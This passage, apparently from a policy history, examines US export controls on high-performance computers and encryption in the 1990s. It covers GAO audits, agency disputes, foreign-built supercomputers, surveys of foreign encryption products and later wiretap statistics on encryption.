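The score accounts for communication between processors in only one way. If a standard network connects the servers, exporters count just one server, which is why the Cray XT3 scored far higher than the same chips on Ethernet. The exemption also covers InfiniBand and Myrinet, which builders of scientific clusters used because they were much faster than ordinary office networks. A foreign laboratory could therefore assemble a very powerful machine from servers that each had a very low score.

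Upgrades are also still a weak point. Some manufacturers shipped computers with part of their power switched off and turned it on later for a fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide rates such a machine by its speed when shipped, if only the maker or its agent can raise that speed. Memory still does not affect the score, and the guide says that adjusting the software can sometimes double a program's speed on the same machine. The Bureau accepts these errors because an exporter can usually work out the score from published specifications, and a government auditor can check it.

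## Government audits of the supercomputer rules, and what Russia, China and India built

American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence about a year after the limits of January 1996 took effect. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on proliferation, asked GAO what the government had based those limits on, how licensing had changed since, and whether countries such as Russia and China could get similar machines elsewhere. Congress separately told GAO to review the security risks of selling Tier 3 countries computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops.

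GAO published both reports on 16 September 1998, and the subcommittee held a hearing the same afternoon. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), includes a long reply from William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, explained that his staff had asked how officials reached their decision and whether they had enough information to make it, but had not tried to work out the right limit themselves.

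### The evidence behind the 1996 limits

Officials in five agencies referred GAO to the same 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues. GAO thought the study's evidence was too weak to justify relying on it so heavily. The study called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops uncontrollable, but it didn't measure how many were in use worldwide or estimate what tracking them would cost. It defined controllability partly by what government and industry were willing to pay. Johnson agreed with Cochran that, under this definition, a government that refused to spend anything could call any computer uncontrollable.

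Reinsch answered that Goodman and colleagues had received confidential sales figures from manufacturers and could not print them. He also argued that the 1998 market matched the study's predictions, and that this was the best evidence anyone could ask for. That is a fair reply about how far the machines had spread, but it doesn't supply the missing estimate of what it would have cost to keep track of them.

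Part of the decision was undocumented. Officials could not explain why they required licences to sell military buyers computers above 2,000 Mtops when, according to their main study, nobody could control exports of machines twice as fast. They told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative, and that nobody had kept minutes of the meetings. The National Security Council refused to meet the auditors, so there may have been analysis that GAO never saw.

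GAO's more serious complaint was that nobody had worked out what the buyers could do with the computers. The government had asked Goodman and colleagues to assess this for the countries of concern, but they found that the government did not collect the necessary data. The Defense Department said it had "considered" the risks, but it had instead listed how American forces used computers. A former Defense official told GAO that nobody had asked the department for a threat assessment.

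Officials had instead sorted countries into tiers by six criteria: their weapons programmes, their membership of non-proliferation agreements, their own export controls, their relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions and their licensing history. These criteria helped identify countries of concern, but not how fast a computer had to be to help them. By September 1998 the government had answered that question only for nuclear weapons, in a study it finished more than two years after the new limits took effect.

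Reinsch conceded that officials had first asked what they could control and only then looked at national security, but he thought this order was sensible. He said engineers can design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, so selling PCs does harm security, but no government can stop the sales. Johnson wanted the opposite order, because if a computer poses no risk, there is no reason to control it, whatever its speed. Each man defended half of the test that Goodman and colleagues had proposed, which requires both a machine that governments can withhold and an important task that needs it.

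### Two meanings of "available"

GAO looked for foreign competitors and found few. Three Japanese companies competed with American firms worldwide, two of them mainly in machines of about 20,000 Mtops and above. Fujitsu, one of the three, gave sales figures only by region, and the other two reported no sales to Tier 3 countries. A German company had sold several computers above 2,000 Mtops to Tier 3 countries. A British company said it could make such machines but had never sold one outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones.

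The American exporters GAO interviewed reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in Tier 3 countries. This is fairly strong evidence, because companies that want looser rules have a strong reason to report lost sales. But Silicon Graphics, whose servers had strongly influenced the 1995 lower bound, refused to meet the auditors during a criminal investigation. The companies were also describing business under the relaxed rules, when they could sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in China without a licence, so their answers can't show what sales they would have lost under a stricter limit.

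The Commerce Department objected to GAO's test of foreign availability, though it did not claim that Chinese or Indian companies were taking customers from IBM. Reinsch thought GAO had "probably provided the right answer to the wrong question". The department told GAO that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense for computers now that dealers resold American machines all over the world. Reinsch's staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered second-hand computers, many of them above 2,000 Mtops, and European governments did not enforce American rules on resale.

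GAO was using the legal definition of foreign availability, which requires enough comparable goods from non-American suppliers who sell without restriction. Commerce was counting machines that nobody could track, wherever they came from. The two tests give different answers for the same computer:

| Case | Available by GAO's test? | Available by Commerce's test? |
|---|---|---|
| A used American server on sale in the Netherlands | No, because it is American | Yes, because nobody tracks the resale |
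| A large Japanese supercomputer | No, because Japan restricts its export | No, because there are few and the maker knows where they are |
| A dozen Chinese machines built for weapons designers | No, because there are too few | Yes, because a weapons programme needs only a few |

The third case came from Reinsch himself, who said that China could meet many of its weapons needs with "four or five, or maybe ten" computers and did not need an industry that could compete with IBM to make them.

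The legal test better measures harm to exporters, since a firm loses a sale to a foreign rival only if the rival has a computer to sell. Commerce's test more directly measures whether a control slows anyone, because a weapons laboratory can use a computer no matter who made it. But GAO was right that Commerce had changed its language. As recently as March 1998, the department had told Congress that the key to effective controls was setting limits "above foreign availability". Commerce also gave GAO no figures for how many powerful computers were in use abroad or on the second-hand market.

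### Who would gain from a faster computer

Commerce also argued that computers were not a "choke point" for making weapons. Reinsch said that American engineers had used computers rated below 1,000 Mtops to build the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in service, and that software skills, manufacturing methods, experience and test data all mattered more than computer speed. GAO replied that the Defense Department's list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare.

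These positions are compatible. An enabling technology makes a weapon better, cheaper or quicker to develop, while a choke point is one the work cannot proceed without. Many supporters of the old embargo had accepted delay as success, and by that standard a control on computers could succeed even if computers were not a choke point. Reinsch's examples show how little computing the existing weapons had required, but they are weaker evidence about what the next generation would need.

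The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished the one detailed study of foreign uses in June 1998. It concluded that the value of a faster computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the designers have good test data. A simulation predicts how a design will behave, and designers need measurements from real explosions to know whether to trust it. As GAO reported the findings, the benefits differed greatly from country to country:

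| Country | Likely benefit from high-performance computers |
|---|---|
| China | The greatest, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests |
| India and Pakistan | Better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops, thanks to data from their tests of May 1998 |
| Russia | Less, because it had tested so much, but more confidence in its existing weapons |
| A new nuclear state | Little, because personal computers are adequate for simple designs |

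China probably came first because it had enough test data to check its simulations but had run far fewer tests than Russia. The last row supports Reinsch's point about PCs, since a computer control could hardly stop a country from designing its first bomb. The first two rows support his critics. Most American high-performance computers exported in 1996 and 1997 fell between 2,000 and 5,000 Mtops. India had received 19 machines and China 77, all without individual licences.

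Scientists at the Energy Department laboratories had gathered much of this information before the 1996 decision, but the Commerce Department did not obtain it. Commerce later said that Energy's experts disagreed about how much computers helped foreign weapons programmes, but GAO found no dissent in the official study.

A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was more alarmed about China. Its May 1999 report judged that China was using high-performance computers in nuclear weapons work, and that Chinese organisations developing missiles, satellites, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American machines. The committee looked largely at who had the computers, whereas the Energy Department had estimated how much they could help. A missile institute that owns an American server may use it for design work or for payroll. The committee recommended further study of the effects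 of these exports. The Energy Department and the CIA began a study in the spring of 1999 but, according to GAO, had not finished it by November.

### Computers for weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Over the same period exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300, and nearly all of them needed no licence. GAO cautioned that the looser rules might not fully explain either change.

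The arrangement soon failed in the most important cases. One Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers. Cochran said Russia's atomic energy minister had "almost gloated" over getting the machines. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO also recorded a 1997 sale to a military buyer in China.

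These sales are a natural test of how well exporters screen their own buyers. A seller with ordinary commercial information either could not recognise a weapons laboratory or had too little reason to turn it away. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers, especially in China. Reinsch thought the rules had been clear and the Russian sales broke them.

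The sales are much weaker evidence of military harm. GAO did not look into them because prosecutors were investigating, and nobody has published an account of what the Russian laboratory calculated. By the Energy Department's reasoning, Russian weapons designers had less to gain than Chinese ones. Still, one Energy official believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 Mtops, so American machines could have given its laboratories more speed than Russian ones did.

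### The fate of 938 notices

Congress responded with the 1998 rule that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of sales of computers above 2,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in Tier 3. The department passed each notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

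GAO followed the 938 notices that exporters filed between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Export went ahead without a licence | 828 |
| Notice incomplete | 9 |
| An agency objected, so the exporter needed a licence | 101 |
| – licence approved | 16 |
| – licence denied | 6 |
| – application returned without a decision | 79 |

Agencies stopped up to 85 of the 938 proposed exports, or about 9 percent. They denied only six, but returning an application also blocked the sale unless the exporter tried again, and a Commerce official said that few did. Some of the blocked sales might have fallen through anyway. In a few cases, the exporter instead sold the customer a machine just below 2,000 Mtops, which required no notice.

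The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department raised most of the objections, and Commerce raised three. More than half of the 101 cases involved China, and officials often objected because they thought a telecommunications company was close to the Chinese military. Agencies objected to 21 of the 39 notices for India, mainly because of the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests. They objected to only three of the 94 notices for Russia, although Russian laboratories had done much to prompt the law.

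Nine of the blocked or licensed exports were for customers who had earlier received American computers without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the rule was identifying suspect buyers. Commerce pointed out that the nine amounted to only 2.6 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. We can't tell from this comparison how many other suspect buyers there were, because the agencies reviewed only customers who ordered again.

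Congress also required an official to visit every computer above 2,000 Mtops after it reached a Tier 3 country. In the first year exporters shipped 390 such machines and officials checked 104. Of the 191 sent to China, they checked one. The Chinese government refused all visits until June 1998. After it agreed to allow them, 82 more computers arrived without the Chinese certificate that the agreement called for, because American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one.

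Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. But it counted as incomplete a check in which it discovered that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so the perfect record is less reassuring than it looks.

Even a completed visit mostly confirmed where a computer was. Officials at the Energy laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what the computer was calculating, and that inspectors lacked the training to find out. Western engineers had spent years on site with some of the large machines sold to the Soviet Union, but by 1998 Commerce no longer read computer logs and left exporters to monitor licence conditions. Reinsch estimated that a six-week trip to visit 20 machines cost $30,000 to $40,000. He would have preferred to visit suspicious buyers more thoroughly and skip those whose supplier had visited two weeks earlier.

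### From single machines to clusters

President Clinton raised the limits again in July 1999, this time with a written justification that the law now required. GAO found that his report covered foreign supply and military uses but omitted the effect of those uses on American security, which Congress had also asked for. The report instead discussed the importance of a healthy American computer industry. The Defense Department supported this argument because it bought too little to keep the manufacturers in business and relied on research funded by their exports. But Tier 3 countries had received only about 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports in 1996 and 1997.

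GAO also complained that the president's report never defined "widely available" or "controllable". Officials had based the new civilian limit of 12,300 Mtops on a server with eight Intel Pentium processors, due on the market in 2000, which Intel expected to score 12,251. They assumed that such servers would be too common to track. GAO replied that customers had to return to the manufacturer to add processors, which is a real obstacle to secret upgrades. It also cited an industry forecast that fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers would be sold in 2000, but that hardly helps its case, since manufacturers had told Goodman and colleagues that even several thousand machines were hard to track.

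Approvals had meanwhile grown greatly. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them for China. These figures include processors for upgrades, and exporters did not always use their approvals. Only 141 of the 4,092 involved a machine below 7,000 Mtops that needed a licence, usually because the buyer might have military or weapons connections.

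In 1998 GAO's specialist told the senators that experts disagreed about how well clusters of ordinary computers worked. By December 2000 people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 Mtops from parts on general sale, two and a half times the Tier 3 limit of 28,000, and GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was "ineffective". It printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility, which American exporters could supply only under special restrictions because of its suspected links to weapons work, was advertising its own cluster.

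This brought GAO close to Commerce's position that the components mattered more than the finished computer. But the 70,000 figure overstates what a cluster could do for a weapons designer, because linked machines can fall far short of their combined rating, as the 1995 weather experiment had shown. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

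GAO recommended that a panel of experts look for a better system, and that the Defense Department decide what countermeasures the spread of computing required. Both departments said they were already reviewing these matters but provided no documents when GAO asked for them. In August 2002, after the limit had risen to 190,000 Mtops, GAO again found the justification inadequate. The change to Adjusted Peak Performance in 2006 brought a new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, and GAO found that the justification for it still did not fully meet the 1998 law. These later audits show that the government's reasoning was poor, but they don't show that the limits were too high.

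### What the denied countries built

The best evidence on whether American machines were worth withholding is what Russia, China and India could make for themselves. GAO collected what was known in 1998:

| Country | Machines | Estimated speed (Mtops) | Technology | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Galaxy and Dawning | About 2,500 | Based on American technology | China announced 13,000 for its latest Galaxy, which US officials had not confirmed |
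| India | Param | About 2,000 | American processors | US officials could not get access to test it |
| Russia | Several designs over 30 years | No more than 2,000 | Russian and American processors | The ceiling is one official's view |

All three countries built their machines in small numbers, and observers put Russia between three and ten years behind the West. China's builders had passed the American limit for civilian buyers if the 13,000 Mtops figure was right, but had not matched the Western servers that first shipped in about 1993 if their best was 2,500. Reinsch rated Chinese production somewhat higher than GAO did. He also noted that Indian officials claimed to have analysed their 1998 nuclear tests on Indian computers.

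Whether the controls pushed these countries to build their own machines depends partly on when the work began. Engineers at a Chinese military university started the first Galaxy in the late 1970s and finished it in 1983. CoCom's embargo was in place throughout, so there is no earlier period of free trade to compare their effort with. Russian designers also worked under an embargo until the 1990s. They then had easier access to American processors, but GAO reported that they suffered from economic problems and a lack of customers.

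India's Param is the clearest case of a supercomputer built after an export refusal. In the 1980s India wanted a powerful Cray for a research institute, but the United States would sell it only a smaller model for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a development centre in 1988, and the first Param ran in 1991, using British processors at first and later American ones. The refusal probably did stimulate the project, but India did not have to make its own processors. Similarly, the Chinese firms that lost access to one kind of component after 2007 could still buy the rest.

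China's Sunway TaihuLight came too soon after an American export refusal in 2015 to have been a response to it, though it looks like an even more striking one. That year the United States refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world, because American officials believed that its operators were helping to develop nuclear weapons. TaihuLight used processors designed in China. In June 2016 it took first place in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at 93 quadrillion operations a second, compared with about 34 quadrillion for Tianhe-2.

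A new processor takes years to develop, and an earlier chip from the same family was already running another Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The refusal therefore cannot have started the project that produced TaihuLight, though it may have brought more money and urgency to later Chinese designs.

Tianhe-2 shows the effect of the refusal more clearly. Its builders, at the same university that had made the Galaxy, replaced the Intel accelerator chips with their own. They presented that design within months of the refusal, so they too must have begun it earlier. The upgraded machine entered the Top500 in 2018, roughly two years later than planned, at about 61 quadrillion operations a second. Some of the delay may have come from ordinary engineering trouble, so the refusal held back one machine by about two years at most. Another Chinese computer had already passed the upgraded machine's speed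 by then.

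## Official reviews and market surveys of encryption controls

GAO's auditors could at least count computers and ask whether an official had visited them. Reviewers of the encryption controls had much less to count, because anyone can copy a program a million times at almost no cost. In the 1990s these reviewers relied mainly on testimony, product lists and sales estimates. Court records of police wiretaps later provided a partial check on officials' predictions.

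### From 40-bit keys to any length

Until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the fullest review of the subject, lists the changes that followed. Officials began with products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering, since these don't hide messages. By 1990 they had moved all of these to the Commerce Department's more lenient list.

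In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, on mass-market programs that encrypt messages. A program that used RC2 or RC4, two commercial encryption methods, with 40-bit keys would move to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction after a single review. To show that it had implemented the method correctly, a company encrypted a test message with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

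The Clinton administration then looked for encryption that would be strong against everyone except the government. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting voice calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and officers with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive calls in 1994 and hoped that industry would follow, but companies objected strongly to letting government agencies hold the keys. Walker (1994), president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told Congress he opposed the scheme.

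Officials kept the idea but proposed that private companies hold the spare keys. In 1996 they began to call the system "key recovery", because a business could also use it to recover files after losing its own key. The rules of December 1996, which put most encryption under the Commerce Department, let exporters sell products with any key length if the products included key recovery. Exporters could also sell 56-bit products without it, but only for two years and only if they were developing a key recovery system. Licences lasted six months so that officials could refuse to renew them if a company made no progress.

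American law did not limit encryption inside the United States, and the administration doubted it could change that. But most companies did not want to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the export rules also affected what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a deliberate, indirect way to influence the home market.

The plan depended on other governments adopting key recovery too, since foreign customers could otherwise buy products without it. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that neither endorsed nor rejected the idea, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. In the spring of 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. That September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without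 key recovery to all but seven countries. Further rules in December let companies sell stronger products to some users, including foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers and health-care organisations.

By 1999, 257 members of the House of Representatives, well over half, had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls further. The administration opposed the bill, but in September it announced most of the changes industry wanted, and these took effect under the rules of January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the computer industry saw the rules as a victory. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, though in July 2000 officials announced that they would drop this requirement for the European Union and eight other countries.

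### What the agencies hoped to delay

The National Research Council concluded from discussions with American intelligence officials that the purposes of the controls were to delay the spread and use of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. The officials did not expect to keep strong encryption from the world forever, and they accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run.

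In July 1999, the NSA's deputy director argued to Congress against lifting the controls at once (McNamara 1999, *Statement for the Record*). She said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, and that immediate decontrol would "accelerate the use of encryption" by many adversaries and deprive the NSA of information it could currently collect. She also valued the licence reviews because they showed the agency what companies were exporting, to whom and why.

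The agency cared more about how many people used a good program than about whether one existed. In 1993 the government began a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, whose free email program PGP had spread over the internet. According to the National Research Council, officials believed that two copies of a good program abroad posed no plausible threat, but that 20 million copies might. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law article, adds that widespread use also removes a clue. When few people encrypt, an encrypted message suggests that its sender has something to hide, even if nobody can read it.

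The greatest danger to the agency was therefore encryption that was built into popular software and worked automatically. Delaying that was a more modest aim than stopping hostile governments from encrypting their messages. The controls could not stop them, because the major powers already made their own ciphers and some foreign targets used encryption that was in practice unbreakable.

Police agencies had a different problem, as McNamara stressed. They mostly investigated people inside the United States, who could legally use any encryption they liked. Speaking for the Justice Department, Robert Litt called the wide spread of unbreakable encryption "a serious threat to public safety" unless it gave law enforcement some means of access (*Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, 1997). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*, FBI director Louis Freeh went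 further in September 1997 and asked for key recovery in products sold in the United States, but the administration did not adopt this position.

Still, the FBI saw a domestic benefit in the export rules. It told the National Research Council in 1995 that the rules might well have slowed the spread of encryption products and reduced their sales to Americans. Exporters complained of the same effect.

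### The National Research Council's verdict

Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the Council's 16-member committee. The thirteen members with security clearances could see secret evidence, and they concluded that the secret details mattered in particular operations but not to the general argument. The committee published its whole report. It questioned officials, took testimony from companies and examined brochures and manuals for foreign products. Some companies would speak only in confidence because they feared criticism might hurt their next licence application.

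The committee found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It reasoned that the controls clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, that American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and that foreign companies had not filled the gap because very few of them offered encryption inside ordinary software.

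This is good evidence that the controls reduced supply, but it doesn't show how long the delay lasted. The committee admitted that Americans rarely used encryption either. It thought low use abroad probably came from both the controls and a general lack of interest in security, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Readers also can't check how much secret evidence influenced its judgment.

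Exporters and officials gave the committee very different accounts of the system. Officials said they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had told them informally to expect a refusal, much as sellers had withdrawn requests to CoCom. Officials also reported that decisions took only days or weeks, but they started counting when the formal application arrived, after the company had negotiated changes to its product.

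The committee advised the government to relax the controls gradually but not abolish them. It wanted companies to be able to export products with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method the government had adopted in the 1970s, as easily as 40-bit products. It also wanted officials to raise the limit from time to time after that. Exporters would have to give the government their technical designs in confidence. The National Research Council said that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

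The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only rich and determined organisations could break it. That forecast soon failed, when privacy campaigners broke a 56-bit key in 1998 for less than $250,000. By the time the government adopted the committee's limit late that year, letting companies export DES without promising key recovery, the limit was already out of date.

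### Two surveys of foreign products

The National Security Advisor ordered a study of the encryption market in late 1994, after software companies complained that the controls did nothing for security and hurt their sales. The Commerce Department and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and published a declassified version the following January. *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch, 1996) describes their methods. Staff at 31 American embassies reported on local markets. Commerce sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies but received only 36 replies. Officials also bought 28 foreign encryption programs, which NSA codebreakers examined.

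Encryption software made up only 1 to 3 percent of the software market. The study divided it into general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, and programs sold purely for security. Almost all the general-purpose programs were American, and most used keys of 40 bits or less so that their makers could export them freely. American security programs faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel, although buyers often preferred a supplier from their own country.

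Outside government, Trusted Information Systems had kept a list of encryption products since April 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products in 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports an update of the list at George Washington University. The researchers found most of their new entries by searching the web, and they also appealed for information on mailing lists and read trade magazines.

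| | Commerce/NSA, 1995 | George Washington University, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 28 obtained and tested | 805 listed |
| Countries | Embassy reports from 31 | 35 with manufacturers |
| Strong encryption | Some products advertised DES | At least 167 products offered methods stronger than DES |
| Quality | Varied widely; some products weaker than advertised | On average comparable to American products |
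| Possible bias | Both agencies helped to run the controls | A lobby group against the controls paid part of the cost |

Britain had the most products in 1999, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Most of the new products were software, mainly for protecting email and connections between offices. Hoffman and colleagues counted a product as strong if it used one of five methods with long keys. At least 123 products used Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. The 167 strong products were about 21 percent of the total, but many others used ordinary 56-bit DES, so the share that exceeded the 40-bit limit was higher.

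The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because a country can have dozens of small security firms and no word processor of its own. The counts also used different methods, so the increase from 28 to 805 does not measure growth. A better measure is the change between the two versions of the longer list, which grew by 149 products in about a year and a half, though some of that increase may come from more thorough searching.

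The judgments of quality are harder to reconcile. A web page can show that a program offers Triple DES, but not whether its programmers made a mistake. The NSA's specialists examined the programs themselves, which is a much better test, but the government's public summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48* does not give the number of the 28 that they found weak. The NSA also had an interest in finding foreign products poor, because good ones would weaken the case for the controls.

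The National Research Council had itself checked foreign brochures and manuals and found many flaws. One British program accepted keys of a single character. An Israeli product had a master password that the manufacturer supplied. But American products were not obviously better. A reviewer for an American computer magazine, who had no training in codebreaking, opened protected files from four of eight popular programs in less than two hours. Wolfe (1998) also disputed the superiority of American encryption in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*.

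### Why a list of products does not measure use

Each entry on the list counted as one product, regardless of how many customers it had. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all the products on its list in 1996 but physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. Some may have sold very few copies, while others could have been important without appearing so on the list. For example, Hoffman and colleagues describe a German company, Brokat, that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and won half of the European market for internet banking software.

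The NSA used the same distinction in its own defence. William Crowell, then its deputy director, told a House committee in July 1997 that a bill to lift the controls would "directly threaten national security" (Crowell (1997), in *excerpt from William P. Crowell*). *Re* (1997), a mailing-list reply, reproduces a heading from another part of his testimony, "Despite Being Available, Encryption is Not Being Widely Used".

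Encrypted messages also need a suitable program at both ends. Suppose that 5 percent of email users install one, and that people write to each other at random. Only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of messages can be encrypted. If every email program encrypted messages by default, nearly all of them could be, so 20 times as many users would produce about 400 times as many encrypted messages. Real users do not choose their correspondents at random, so a group of careful people could protect most of its own mail. But the example shows why the NSA might worry less about 805 separate products than about one change to a popular email program.

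How long the 40-bit limit remained effective depends on which foreign products one compares it with. Foreign security products already offered 56-bit DES while American companies were limited to 40 bits, so compared with those products the limit was out of date almost from the start. But foreign word processors and browsers with strong encryption hardly existed, so the limit could still slow the spread of encryption to ordinary users.

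Know-how was easier to export than finished software. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had developed a version of PGP from a printed book. American companies could legally export the book but not the program. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Dutch firm then sold the Swiss version under the PGP name.

### Wiretaps after the controls ended

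American courts publish a yearly count of the wiretaps that judges authorise in criminal cases, and since 2000 they have also reported when those wiretaps encountered encryption. These figures provide a rough test of officials' predictions about how the spread of strong encryption would affect police work.

Police encountered encryption in 109 wiretaps between 2000 and 2011, about nine a year, and it never defeated them, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. The first failures appeared in the wiretap report for 2012. In 2013, state police failed to break the encryption in nine cases, according to the blogger Dissent's *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times* (2014). The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reports that encounters with encryption in state cases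 then fell from 22 in 2014 to seven in 2015.

The numbers are now far higher. The table combines state and federal wiretaps. Its 2015 figures come partly from The Washington Times (2016), and its figures for later years come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* and the two reports before it.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Police met encryption | Police could not read the messages |
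|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | | 109 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 218 of 238 state cases |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

In 2015 encryption prevented police from reading intercepted communications in about 0.3 percent of authorised wiretaps. By 2025 the share had reached 28 percent, or about 35 percent excluding the 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors had filed no report. When police encounter encryption now, they fail to decrypt it more than nine times out of ten.

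Officials were right that encryption could block wiretaps on a large scale but wrong about how soon. The surge came long after January 2000, following a change in popular products. WhatsApp, for example, switched on encryption for all its users in April 2016. That fits the NSA's belief that encryption matters most when it is built in and automatic. It also means the rules of 2000 removed an obstacle but did not cause the change by themselves. American companies could hardly have offered such services worldwide under the old limits, but most waited more than ten years after the limits ended to do so.

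Police who can't read a suspect's messages may still hear ordinary phone calls on the same line, so a blocked wiretap does not necessarily mean a failed investigation. The published totals don't show how much police missed. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, while convictions fell by 30 percent, but neither figure separates the cases that involved encryption from the rest.

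### What the wiretap counts leave out

The largest omission is foreign intelligence, the main reason for the controls. The court reports exclude wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and NSA interception abroad. No public data series shows how many foreign messages the agency could read before and after 2000. McNamara's prediction that the NSA would lose essential intelligence therefore remains untested in public.

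The counts also leave out seized phones and computers. In October 2017 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that in 11 months his agents had failed to get data from 6,900 devices, half of those they had tried to open, according to MacRumors' *FBI Unable to Crack 6900 Devices* (2017). The next year the FBI admitted that its counts of locked devices were inflated. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) had already reported an FBI official's concession that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data" on encryption. Locked devices obstruct some investigations, but these figures can't show how many.

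The reports also omit wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to defeat them. Authorised wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, perhaps partly for this reason. But the totals also depend on paperwork. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the 2025 drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of old cases the year before. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted wiretapping* explains that prosecutors often file their forms late or not at all, and that they interpret the categories differently. Small year-to-year changes therefore mean little, though faulty forms could hardly produce a rise from 13 cases to more than 500.

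### Controls, patents, cost and indifference

Supporters of the controls pointed out that few foreigners used encryption. But few Americans used it either, although no law stopped them, which suggests that weak demand mattered a great deal. People bought spreadsheets to do calculations and seldom asked how well the software encrypted their data.

The comparison with the United States is imperfect because the export controls also made weak encryption the default in American products, and most users did not care enough to change it. Netscape, a leading maker of web browsers, sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption. It limited the free internet version to 40 bits because anyone abroad could download it, but most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft likewise shipped an edition of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as standard,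 and left Americans to install something stronger themselves.

The best-known patent on public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, belonged to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and RSA Data Security held an exclusive licence to it. The patent, which expired in September 2000, applied only in the United States, so it could make encryption more expensive for Americans but can't explain why so few Europeans used encryption. DES needed no licence fee anywhere. Patents were probably a small obstacle for a company like Netscape and a larger one for people who wrote free software.

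The National Research Council thought that adding DES to a product cost little. Companies spent much more on selling and supporting two versions, and the controls caused that expense. But users would have faced some burdens under any rules, because they had to manage keys and needed programs compatible with those of their customers and suppliers.

Netscape's browser, a leading American product, gives the clearest measure of how long the controls delayed strong encryption abroad. Americans could buy the 128-bit version by February 1996, but most foreigners could not legally get a copy of equal strength until January 2000, about four years later. The delay mainly affected ordinary users, because banks and some other users had exceptions and a determined foreigner could find a copy or a local substitute.

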